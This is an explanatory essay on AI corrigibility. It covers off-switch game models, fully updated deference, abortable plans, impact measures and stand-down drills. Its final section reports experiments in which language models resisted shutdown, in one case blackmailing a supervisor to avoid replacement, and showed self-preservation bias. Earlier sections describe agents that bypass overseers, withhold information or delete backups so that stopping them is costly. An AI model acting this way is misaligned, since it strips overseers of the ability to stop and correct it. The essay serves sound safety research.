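The worked example uses one error rate for both kinds of mistake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error. They show that the machine's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average value of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

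A confident system is more likely to bypass a human who blocks good changes than one who approves bad ones. For the system that assigns a 95 per cent probability to the change being good, acting at once is worth 8.5. One pharmacist approves every good change but catches only one bad change in ten. Waiting for her is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × 20 × 0.9 = 8.6, so the system waits. Her colleague catches every bad change but also blocks 11 per cent of the good ones. Waiting for him is worth 9.5 × 0.89 = 8.46, so the system goes ahead. It defers to the pharmacist who approves nearly everything and bypasses the careful one, which is close to the opposite of what a hospital would want from an off-switch.

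A human may also decide correctly but send a misleading signal. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, mentions noisy channels, lies and self-deception as possible causes. In his example, an assistant program, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences, but only 40.5 − 41ε if her answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob therefore books without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

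Neth accepts that it can be reasonable for Rob to ignore an answer that is probably misleading, as long as Rob started with reasonable beliefs about Alice. But the approach was supposed to spare designers from writing down the right goal, and he thinks giving a machine the right initial beliefs about what people want is presumably just as hard. A machine with strange initial beliefs could be just as confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange.

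Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off by its own estimate. That theorem is about learning, but deferring also commits the machine to doing what the human says. If ε is 2 per cent, deferring to Alice is worth about 39.7 to Rob, while hearing her answer and then deciding for itself is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

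Even a willingness to learn isn't guaranteed. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a machine that understood its own limits would have to allow for mistakes in its updating. Neth points out that any agent that allows for such mistakes will, in some situation, expect to do better by refusing free information.

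These arguments show that deference can fail, but not how often it would. Rob gains so little by asking, 0.5 on top of 40, that even a small chance of a misleading answer would change its choice. A less certain machine would still ask if misleading answers were much more likely. Neth replies that misleading signals are common and that a single failure might do irreversible harm.

### Fully updated deference

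A capable machine is unlikely to remain uncertain if it can learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about its objective. If there were other sources, the machine might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

MIRI researchers developed this into an objection they call the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post, presents it as their response to Stuart Russell's Berkeley research group, whose members worked on the off-switch game. The LessWrong wiki entry *updated deference* contains the argument.

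Suppose an AI thinks that one of three very different utility functions is right, that each is equally likely, and that people know which one it is. Suppose also, for illustration, that if the AI picks one at random and pursues it, it gets 10 if it guessed correctly and 0 otherwise, or about 3.3 on average. If it lets people shut it down and pursue their own aims, they achieve 6, because they have the right aims but are less capable. The AI would therefore accept shutdown if these were its only options. But if it stays on long enough to learn the right utility function by watching people, it can expect nearly 10. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

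Designers can't easily stop the AI from learning about the right utility function while preserving its reason to defer. The AI has a reason to defer only if people tend to act on that function, and if they do, it can learn about the function by watching them. If no observation could show which utility function is right, the AI would maximise an average of the possible functions, which is equivalent to having a fixed goal.

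If an AI reliably learned what people truly value, they would have much less need for an off-switch. The wiki entry argues that, as of 2017, nobody knew how to give an AI initial beliefs that would lead it to learn this. The AI might instead become confident in the wrong goal and resist attempts to change the beliefs that led to it. The blog post illustrates this with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. That uncertainty gives it a reason to ask people about colours but no reason to let them stop it.

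*The Off-Switch Game* contains a partial reply. Even a machine that knew a human's utility function exactly might have a reason to defer to her, because she might know an important fact about the world that it doesn't. This seems right for a system with limited access to the hospital, but it is less reassuring for a very capable system, which could probably collect most of the facts its operators have.

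Another possible reply is that the AI should treat an attempt to shut it down as evidence that its learning has gone wrong. The wiki entry responds that the AI would update on that evidence too and then trust its new conclusions. The entry suggests finding a way to make an AI believe that its reasoning will lead to the wrong answer even after it has taken this belief into account. It compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the wrong one. It leaves the design of such an AI as an open problem.

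### A mistake in the code

A machine can also be wrong about its goal in a way that its uncertainty doesn't cover. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example based on a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a human values by observing what she does. In Carey's example, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. But one machine in ten has a plus sign where the minus should be, so it calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

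The faulty machine is uncertain about θ and could learn it from the human, but this wouldn't change its choice, because it thinks the risky action is better whatever θ is. It takes the risky action against her orders and carries on when she tells it to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These losses reduce her average by 2.5, which is more than she can gain from all the other cases, so she would be better off without the machine.

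Carey also considers a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The machine obeys the human for a trial period, and if it predicts her instructions poorly, it defers to her from then on. Carey answers that a machine could pass this test and still be faulty. If its model doesn't distinguish cancelling an order from postponing it, the machine could correctly predict "cancel or postpone" every time the pharmacist cancelled an order during the trial, and afterward postpone orders she wanted cancelled.

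Forcing the machine to obey shutdown commands helps in Carey's example. The human can order the safe action and shut down any machine that does something else. She then gets 1 from nine machines in ten and 0 from the tenth, an average of 0.9. But this fails if the faulty machine can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where she can stop it. Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its goals or beliefs contain errors. He thought such a design was feasible within CIRL but left it to future work.

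### When the machine knows more

The ordering system may also have information the pharmacist lacks, such as how much stock a supplier has left. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an information gap can lead a machine to bypass even a perfectly rational human whose interests it shares.

In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files from a human's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following values:

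| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

The assistant can always defer without reducing the expected value if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Garber and colleagues found that, between these extremes, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less often.

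This happens partly because a request for permission gives the human information. In the example, she can infer from the request that the code is modern. If her own information changes, the most useful thing for the assistant to signal may also change. If the assistant can tell her everything it has seen, it is optimal to defer every time, but if it can send only a few messages, it may defer less than if it could send none.

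The assistant in this example skips the question because the human benefits on average, so it is not obviously misbehaving. But to her, it would look the same as an assistant with the wrong values in its table.

Garber and colleagues also assume that asking doesn't itself reduce the payoff. They say Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. The ordering system that is 95 per cent sure gains only 1 unit by asking a perfect pharmacist. If answering took up more than 1 unit's worth of her time, the system wouldn't ask.

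### The four requirements

According to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), this approach meets all four of the 2015 requirements for corrigibility in some toy problems. For example, the ordering system that is 60 per cent sure of its change tolerates shutdown as long as the pharmacist's error rate is below 0.43. It also has a reason to accept corrections that tell it more about what she wants, though not necessarily changes to the initial beliefs it uses to interpret those corrections.

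The clearest advantage is that the system has a reason to repair its off-switch. If someone cuts the cable to the switch, the system's best remaining option is worth 0, whereas waiting is worth 6 with a working switch and a reliable pharmacist. The system would therefore give up as much as 6 units to mend the cable, while the utility-indifferent agent wouldn't give up even one. For the same reason, it would have a reason to make any program it created ask the pharmacist before making such a change. But a system that was 95 per cent sure would give up at most 1 unit for the repair, and one that was certain would give up nothing.

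The approach does less to keep the system honest. The system usually has a reason to keep the pharmacist informed, because it relies on her decision. But Garber and colleagues found that when the human doesn't consider what the system's request implies, giving her more information can lead to a worse result. The system could then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

All of this assumes that the system considers the right goal possible, that the pharmacist is reliable enough, that asking her has little downside, and that the system can't learn as much another way.

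The game also fixes the value of switching off at 0, whatever the machine has already done. Carey and Everitt point out that an obedient agent could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that even a well-informed human wouldn't want to stop it. If the ordering system had cancelled the old drug and not yet ordered the new one, the pharmacist might have to let it continue. Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition called caution, which requires that people can always shut the agent down without expecting to be worse off than under a neutral baseline.

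## What abortability requires

An agent can stop as soon as its operator presses the shutdown button and still leave people worse off. Yudkowsky gave an example in his 2016 wiki entry *Abortable plans*. An AI told to paint a car pink begins by building tiny machines that will do the painting and can also copy themselves. When the operator then presses the shutdown button, the AI takes no further action, but the machines it has already built may carry on.

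Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if an operator can easily switch it to one with very low net impact on the world. In his example, an AI building machines that copy themselves would design them so that an abort instruction makes all of them, including the copies, self-destruct with as little further action from the AI as possible. The part of the plan already carried out and the abort steps must together have minimal impact.

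Yudkowsky puts this in words only. Rendered as a formula, his condition might be:

D(p_t + a_t, b_t) ≤ ε, for every moment t until the operator accepts the finished work

Here p_t is the part of the plan that the agent has carried out by time t, and a_t is the abort it would carry out if ordered to at that time. D measures the difference between the world that p_t and a_t together produce and a baseline world, b_t, and ε is the largest difference the operator will accept. Yudkowsky doesn't say how to measure D, what the baseline should be or how small ε has to be. He also wants the abort to require little further action, which would add a limit on the length of a_t.

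The condition covers every moment because operators can't choose when they will discover a problem. A town replacing its bridge can easily call off the plan before demolition begins, and has no need to once the new bridge is open. But if it called off the plan during the months in between, it would be left without a bridge.

### What an order to stop can mean

Suppose an agent has to move 1,000 customer accounts from an old billing system to a new one. It works in ten batches of 100, at one batch an hour. For each batch, it copies the records and then directs those customers to the new system. After four batches, the operator tells it to stop. The order could mean at least five things:

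| Response | What happens after 400 accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | The agent does nothing more | 400 customers use the new system and 600 the old one |
| Suspending | The agent pauses but keeps its place in the list | The same, with the fifth batch ready to start |
| Rolling back | The agent or another program restores the earlier records and settings | All 1,000 customers use the old system, as before |
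| Compensating | The agent or a person makes up for effects that nobody can reverse | A customer who received a wrong bill also receives a correction and a refund |
| Reaching a safe state | The agent or another program does whatever leaves billing in working order | Possibly a mixture of both systems, with no half-copied records |

A shutdown is a permanent halt, an interruption is a suspension, and an abort usually combines rolling back with compensating. A safe state may differ from the plan's starting state, and sometimes the quickest way to reach it is to continue the plan briefly. For example, if an agent is told to abort halfway through copying a record, finishing that record may be safer than stopping immediately.

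Other machines differ in how safely they can stop. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, compares several in *The Law of Stop* (2026). He observes that people can generally stop an escalator at once, but an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. A halted train affects the other trains on its line. Software agents spread their work over models, tools, cloud services and other companies' systems, so a stop in one place may leave the activity running in another.

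The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state. In the migration, a billing manager might accept a mixture of old and new accounts for a day, but not at the end of the month, when the bills go out. A designer therefore can't choose the safe state from the software alone.

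### The price of keeping the old accounts

How easily the operator can abort the migration depends on whether the agent deletes the old copies after each batch or keeps them all until the operator has checked the finished work. The agent decides this before the first batch.

| | Deletes old copies after each batch | Keeps old copies to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original records lost when the operator stops it | 400 | 0 |
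| Records to copy back | 400 | 0 |
| Copies of records in existence at the stop | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Largest number of copies during a full run | 1,100 | 2,000 |

Copying 400 records back may not restore them. Suppose the new system cuts off long notes, and 3 in every 100 accounts have a note that is too long. After four batches, 12 notes have lost their endings, and the agent has deleted the only full versions. If D counts damaged accounts and ε is 0, the plan that deletes as it goes violates the condition on the first batch.

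Keeping the old copies requires room for up to 900 more records and gives thieves a second place to steal customer data. The old copies also go out of date as customers on the new system change their addresses or pay their bills. If 1 per cent of the moved accounts change each hour, there will be about 6 changes by the end of the fourth batch, when the first batch has been in use for three hours, the second for two and the third for one, a total of 600 account-hours. Over the full run, there will be about 45 changes in 4,500 account-hours. If the agent records each change in both systems, it makes about 45 extra writes, which adds 2.25 per cent to the 1,000 copies and 1,000 deletions the job already needs.

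In exchange, the operator can stop after any batch and get the original records back. The plan still includes an irreversible step, the final deletion, but she now has a chance to find the damaged notes first. Emailing each batch of customers about their new account numbers would undermine this, because nobody can unsend 400 emails. The agent could hold the emails until the end, or leave the account numbers unchanged.

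### Measuring what is left behind

Counting damaged accounts is a poor general measure of impact because it would miss harms the designer didn't think of, such as a fault that the copying caused in the payroll system. The wiki entry *low impact* describes a hypothetical agent that avoids large side effects in general, in the hope of avoiding disastrous ones. Such an agent would fill the sorcerer's cauldron while affecting as little else as possible, and it wouldn't paint cars with machines that kept replicating after the cars were painted.

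An agent of this kind needs a baseline as well as a measure of impact. Suppose five customers close their accounts during the four-hour migration for unrelated reasons. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the closures count as impact, and an abort would reopen the accounts. They don't count if the baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, so an abort would leave the accounts closed. The second baseline seems much better, but it requires the agent to predict a world that nobody will ever observe.

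Researchers have proposed two well-known measures. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind introduced relative reachability in 2018. It asks which states of the world the agent could still bring about, compared with the baseline:

penalty = average over states s of max(0, R(b, s) − R(now, s))

R(b, s) measures how easily the agent could reach state s from the baseline, and R(now, s) measures the same from the present state. Suppose the designers list ten possible states of the billing systems, and the original records exist in four of them. R is 1 for a state the agent can reach at once and falls by 0.01 if the agent needs one more step. Deleting the originals makes those four states unreachable, for a penalty of 4/10 = 0.4. Keeping the originals and redirecting the customers puts the same four states one step further away, for a penalty of 0.04/10 = 0.004.

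This measure penalises irreversible acts heavily, which abortability requires. But a realistic world has far too many states to list, and the result depends on how the designers describe them. A plain average also gives the loss of a spelling variant the same weight as the loss of a customer's savings. The formula counts only losses, so it would not penalise an agent for the options it gained by disabling its off-switch.

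Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, counts gains too. The designers choose a set of extra goals, and the agent estimates how much each action would change its ability to achieve them:

penalty(a) = average over goals i of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(do nothing)|

Q_i(a) is the total reward the agent could expect under goal i after action a. If an administrator's password raised this from 5 to 50 for some goal, taking the password would add 45 to the sum, even if the agent never used it. The measure depends on which extra goals the designers choose and how much weight they give the penalty. Stuart Armstrong also described a loophole in which the agent builds a powerful helper while keeping its own abilities about the same. The formula measures only the agent's abilities, so it may register little change.

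Both groups favoured a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, because a baseline in which the agent never acted can give it a reason to undo its own work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under that baseline the agent can collect its reward and then reduce its measured impact by putting the vase back on the belt.

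The stepwise baseline is unsuitable for an abort, however. Once the painting machines exist, doing nothing leaves them running and, by definition, has a penalty of zero. Destroying them changes the agent's situation and has a positive penalty. The measure might have discouraged the agent from building the machines, but afterwards it discourages the clean-up. An abort therefore needs a baseline that goes back to the start of the plan, which brings back the problem of the vase. If an operator stopped an agent that had moved 400 accounts off a failing server, the operator wouldn't want those accounts moved back. The agent can't work this out from a formula for impact unless the formula also takes account of what the operator values.

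### Preparing the abort beforehand

Database engineers worked on calling off half-finished jobs long before anyone worried about AI systems. A database can treat a group of changes as a single transaction and discard all of them if something goes wrong before the end. To do this, it often has to lock the records, which is tolerable for a second but not for a ten-hour migration. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into short transactions, T1, T2 and so on, and writing a compensating transaction, C, for each. If the job fails after its fourth step, the database runs:

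T1, T2, T3, T4, C4, C3, C2, C1

They called such a job a saga. The programmer has to write C4 before anyone knows whether the job will need it, which forces her to notice any step that has no C and lets her put that step as late as possible. Compensation doesn't restore the earlier state exactly, because other people may have acted on the intermediate results. For example, a customer in the second batch might have paid a bill that only the new system had issued, and someone would have to refund or transfer the payment.

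Pilots can safely abort a take-off only up to a certain speed. Before each take-off, the crew of an airliner work out this decision speed, called V1, from the aircraft's weight, the runway length and the conditions. If an engine fails below V1, they can brake and stop on the runway. Above it, they normally continue, because the aircraft can no longer stop in the remaining distance but can climb on the engine power it still has. With constant braking, stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so stopping from 150 knots takes about 15 per cent more runway than from 140.

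A take-off fails the condition of abortability from V1 onwards. People accept this because the crew can still reach safety by flying round and landing. The crew also set V1 before the take-off begins, so they don't have to work out during it whether they can still stop. An agent's operators could likewise require it to mark the last point at which they can abort, and to have a safe way to continue from there.

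Programmers and crews can prepare an abort because they know the steps in advance. A learning system may not, and Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had simulated robots learn to undo a task while they learned to do it. Each robot had two policies. The forward policy earned a reward for the task, and the reset policy earned one for returning to a state like the start. Before the forward policy could take an action, the reset policy had to approve it:

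Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the estimated probability that the robot can still return after taking action a in state s. If Q_min is 0.4, an action with an estimated 30 per cent chance of return triggers an early abort, in which the robot doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over.

These estimates are unreliable in states the robot hasn't visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained several estimators and compared three rules for deciding when to abort. Suppose the estimates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, with the threshold still at 0.4. Under the pessimistic rule, the robot aborts if any estimate is below the threshold, so it aborts here. Under the realist rule, it uses the average, 0.47, and continues. Under the optimistic rule, it aborts only if every estimate is below the threshold, so it also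 continues.

In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets, in which someone restores the environment from outside, by 78 per cent without adding to the steps needed to solve the task. In another gridworld, the agent could finish its task at either of two goals but could return from only one of them. The forward policy did not favour either, but the reset policy kept the agent away from the irreversible goal. On a task of pushing a puck, the robots learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary ones but reached the same reward with half the hard resets. A simulated cheetah that ran near a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and received substantially more reward.

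Of these methods, this one comes closest to a condition that holds at every moment, because the robot checks each action before taking it. But the reset policy learned where the cliffs were only by going over some of them, and a system that acts on real customers can't learn that way. The robot also preserves only what the reset reward measures. If that reward depends only on whether the robot is upright, breaking a vase doesn't lower it. Finally, the method assumes the robot has at least one way to complete the task and still get back, which isn't possible in some tasks.

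### Copies, helpers and other agents

An abort has to apply to everything the agent has started. One of the four requirements for corrigibility is that the agent keep its successors correctable. Abortability requires those successors to undo their work as well as stop when told to.

When helpers copy themselves, an abort that stops nearly all of them may only postpone the problem. Suppose Yudkowsky's painting machines double in number every hour, so that one machine becomes 1,024 after ten hours. If the self-destruct signal works on 99.9 per cent of them, about one survives on average, and ten hours later there are about a thousand again.

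Designers can reverse the default so that a helper needs fresh permission to continue. If each painting machine ran for only ten minutes without a renewal signal, withholding the signal would stop them all, including any the operator had lost track of. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes something similar for broadband network operators. An agent would receive a credential that expires at the end of a maintenance window, and every task it delegated would inherit the same limits. Expiry stops the helpers but doesn't clean up after them. It can also do harm if it interrupts a helper during a repair, so each helper needs its own safe state.

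### Actions that nobody can undo

Some effects of a plan have no abort steps. A patient can't give back a dose of medicine, and a rival can't unread a confidential file. In business software, whether an action can be aborted may depend on timing. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the company has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped.

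Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, lists four steps that people must complete before it is too late to abort: detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the order and confirming its effect. If these steps take 3, 5, 1 and 1 minutes, an abort takes 10 minutes, which is too slow to stop a payment that clears in 8. A faster button would hardly help, because delivering the order takes only one of the ten minutes. Holding every payment for half an hour would help, but it would make payments slower.

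No real plan leaves the world exactly as it was, so a strict reading of abortability would forbid nearly all useful work. A more practical reading requires irreversible steps to be few, come late and need separate approval. A hospital can't apply these limits to every dose of medicine, and operators have to accept that parts of some plans aren't abortable. They can still refuse to assign those parts to an agent they have little reason to trust.

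### Trusting the system to clean up

Aborting a task requires an agent to do more work just when its operator has the most reason to doubt it. If she stops the migration because the agent has been falsifying records, she won't want it to restore 400 accounts. She could revoke all its access at once, but then it couldn't restore them.

The operator can still abort the task if something other than the agent can carry out the abort. Perez stresses that a language model only produces output, which ordinary software turns into actions. The operator can therefore cut the model off from the billing systems and have a separate program, with its own credentials, run the compensating steps. That program needs a list of what to undo. If the agent keeps the list, it could leave out a batch, but the billing systems can record every change themselves. Eurasia Review similarly calls for records that the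 supervised AI can't alter, since a model's own account can't establish that an intervention worked.

A prepared program handles only the effects that its author foresaw. The agent might also have asked another department's software to change some tax codes, perhaps without anyone else knowing. The operator can ask the agent for a list of such effects without restoring its access, then check the list against other records. This works better when the agent leaves something out by mistake than when it hides something deliberately.

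The abort order is also dangerous to leave unprotected, because it sets off many changes at once. A false abort order could reverse a month of a company's work, while a false order to halt might lose it only a morning's. Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator's privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

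### Plans that are expensive to abandon

An agent that would rather finish its work has a reason to make stopping more damaging. Suppose the operator suspects a fault that would do 30 units of damage if the migration continued. If the old copies still exist, aborting would do 5 units of damage, so she aborts. If they don't, aborting would do 50, so she sensibly lets the agent continue. An agent that foresees this can protect its work by deleting the old copies early, without touching the button or telling her anything false.

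She would find it hard to prove a motive, because deleting early also saves storage, and an agent with no interest in its own survival might choose the same plan for that reason alone. Requiring every plan to be abortable, and having someone other than the agent estimate what an abort would involve, is therefore better than looking for signs of bad intent. Eurasia Review adds that operators should practise running essential functions without the AI, so that they never depend on it too much to stop it.

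Two of the designs for shutdown preferences give different results here. In the 100-step job, normal work is worth 100 units and a proper shutdown is worth 10. Suppose shutting down without preparation leaves a mess worth −50 units, and preparing an abort lowers the agent's score by 1 unit whether or not anyone stops the agent.

| Agent | Without preparation | With preparation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
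| Utility-indifferent | 100 | 99 | Doesn't prepare |
| Following Thornley's Neutrality+ | (10 − 50) + 100 = 60 | 9 + 99 = 108 | Prepares |

The utility-indifferent agent saves its unit, just as it did when it left the cable broken. An agent following Neutrality+ ignores the chance of a shutdown but still considers how good a short run would be, so it prepares for one. It does this only if its utility function gives the mess a low enough value. Nobody has tested a trained system for this behaviour.

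### From stop buttons to drills

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. He asks four questions of any such rule: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Yudkowsky's definition addresses only the first.

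Perez also had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal authority for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical means for physical harms and agentic systems. The incidents include deepfakes and fraud, for which there may have been no running plan to call off, so the 80 per cent isn't a failure rate for aborts. The finding about agentic systems is more relevant, and it fits a 2025 survey Perez cites, which reports that many deployed agents lack rollback and similar safeguards.

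His proposals have two layers. The first would require a working way to stop an agent at each site where this is possible, along with public emergency powers and access to the evidence. The second covers stops that fail or come too late, and includes measures to contain and repair the harm. The second comes closest to abortability, but it would repair damage afterward, whereas an abortable plan has the repair ready before the plan starts.

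An organisation with a legal duty to stop an agent may still be unable to do so. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it can no longer access any systems and has stopped acting. The organisation should hold the drill with agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they do together. The agents should get no access until they pass.

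Tsipursky gives a more detailed version. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Because a green light on a dashboard doesn't count as evidence, someone then checks independently whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped, the credentials no longer work, and the logs recorded it all.

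The migration agent could pass both drills and still leave 400 customers in one system and 600 in the other. Both drills test for a complete halt, which is useful, but a drill for abortability would also have to run the abort at many points in the plan and compare the results with a baseline. If a plan has ten stages and the abort fails in only one, a drill at a random stage has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault, and 20 such drills have a 12 per cent chance of all missing it. Testing each stage in turn is more efficient, starting with those just before and after an irreversible step.

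A thorough abort can also destroy evidence. Yudkowsky's machines vanish when they receive the signal, along with any trace of why the operator had to send it. Three American agencies started from the need to preserve evidence in the voluntary practices for AI training and testing they published on 16 October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask organisations to preserve models and their environments as far as an investigation needs, and to check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent. An operator who wanted both a thorough abort and the evidence would have the abort restore the customers' accounts but copy the agent's logs and the damaged records to a place the agent can't reach.

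## How current language models respond to shutdown

A stand-down drill fails at the first step if the agent doesn't stop when told to. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models do so, in experiments that range from a mathematics quiz with a built-in shutdown to recordings of real programming work. Models disobeyed anywhere from never to most of the time, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the order.

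### Mathematics problems and a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known of these experiments in 2025 and published the results in a journal in 2026. They gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would start a shutdown script. If the model still answered later problems, Schlatter and colleagues counted it as resisting.

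OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the experiment, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs, according to Thorstad. Nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown in these runs, so they weren't disobeying anyone. When the user told them to allow it, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the current task, but in only 2 per cent when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

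Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rebuilt the experiment in 2025 and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while it worked. The user had told Gemini beforehand to allow a shutdown, but in 16 per cent of 1,000 runs it did not comply at once. This measure is stricter than Schlatter's because it also counts runs in which the model looked through its files before complying. In the runs without immediate compliance, Gemini wrote that it had to find a way to finish the problems or at least save its answers. In 89 per cent of those runs, it also considered whether the warning was part of the puzzle.

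Rajamanoharan and Nanda then made the instructions more specific, telling the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else and that it should do this by requesting the next problem as usual. Gemini now complied at once in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each did so in all 500 runs. All three also complied when the instructions added that the model would be wiped and replaced with a newer one.

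These results make it unlikely that the models were strongly attached to staying on, but they are less reassuring about the off-switch. Schlatter's group had also tried to write clear instructions, but these didn't completely remove the behaviour. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the Palisade wording in their own version of the experiment, it worked less well than their wording. An emergency stop like this is hard to rely on, because the operator would have to know in advance which of two reasonable-sounding instructions a given model will follow.

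Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude from this research that a model would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that the models couldn't do significant harm by solving mathematics problems, that Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and that clearer instructions removed it. His point about the single model holds only for runs in which the user asked for compliance. Without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. But he is right that a quiz with nothing at stake is very weak evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

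### Models that face replacement

In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, described in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's email. In the case Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from the messages that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

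Lynch and colleagues also removed the model's assigned goal and stated in the emails that the replacement system had exactly the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail, so a wish to finish an assigned task can't be the whole explanation. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had been good for it, or doubted the emails' description of the replacement. Lynch and colleagues could not tell how much each of these contributed. They also wrote the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious move, and they tested models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The experiment therefore shows that such behaviour was possible, but not how common it is in current models.

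Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a subtler sign of self-preservation. They asked a model whether a company should replace its present AI system with a new one that scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average on a few benchmarks. The model answered once as the present system and once as the new one, with the same scores both times. If it recommended keeping the present system in the first role and installing the new one in the second, its answer depended on its role. The model's self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which this happened.

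Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models had a rate above 40 per cent. The highest was 77.7 per cent, for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering, and the lowest was 3.5 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. General ability didn't predict the rate. GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3 per cent and its successor 61.3 per cent, although the successor did better on a hard science test. When playing the old system, models often brought up switching costs or operational risks that the prompt hadn't mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when playing the new one. They did this most when the scores were less than 2 points apart.

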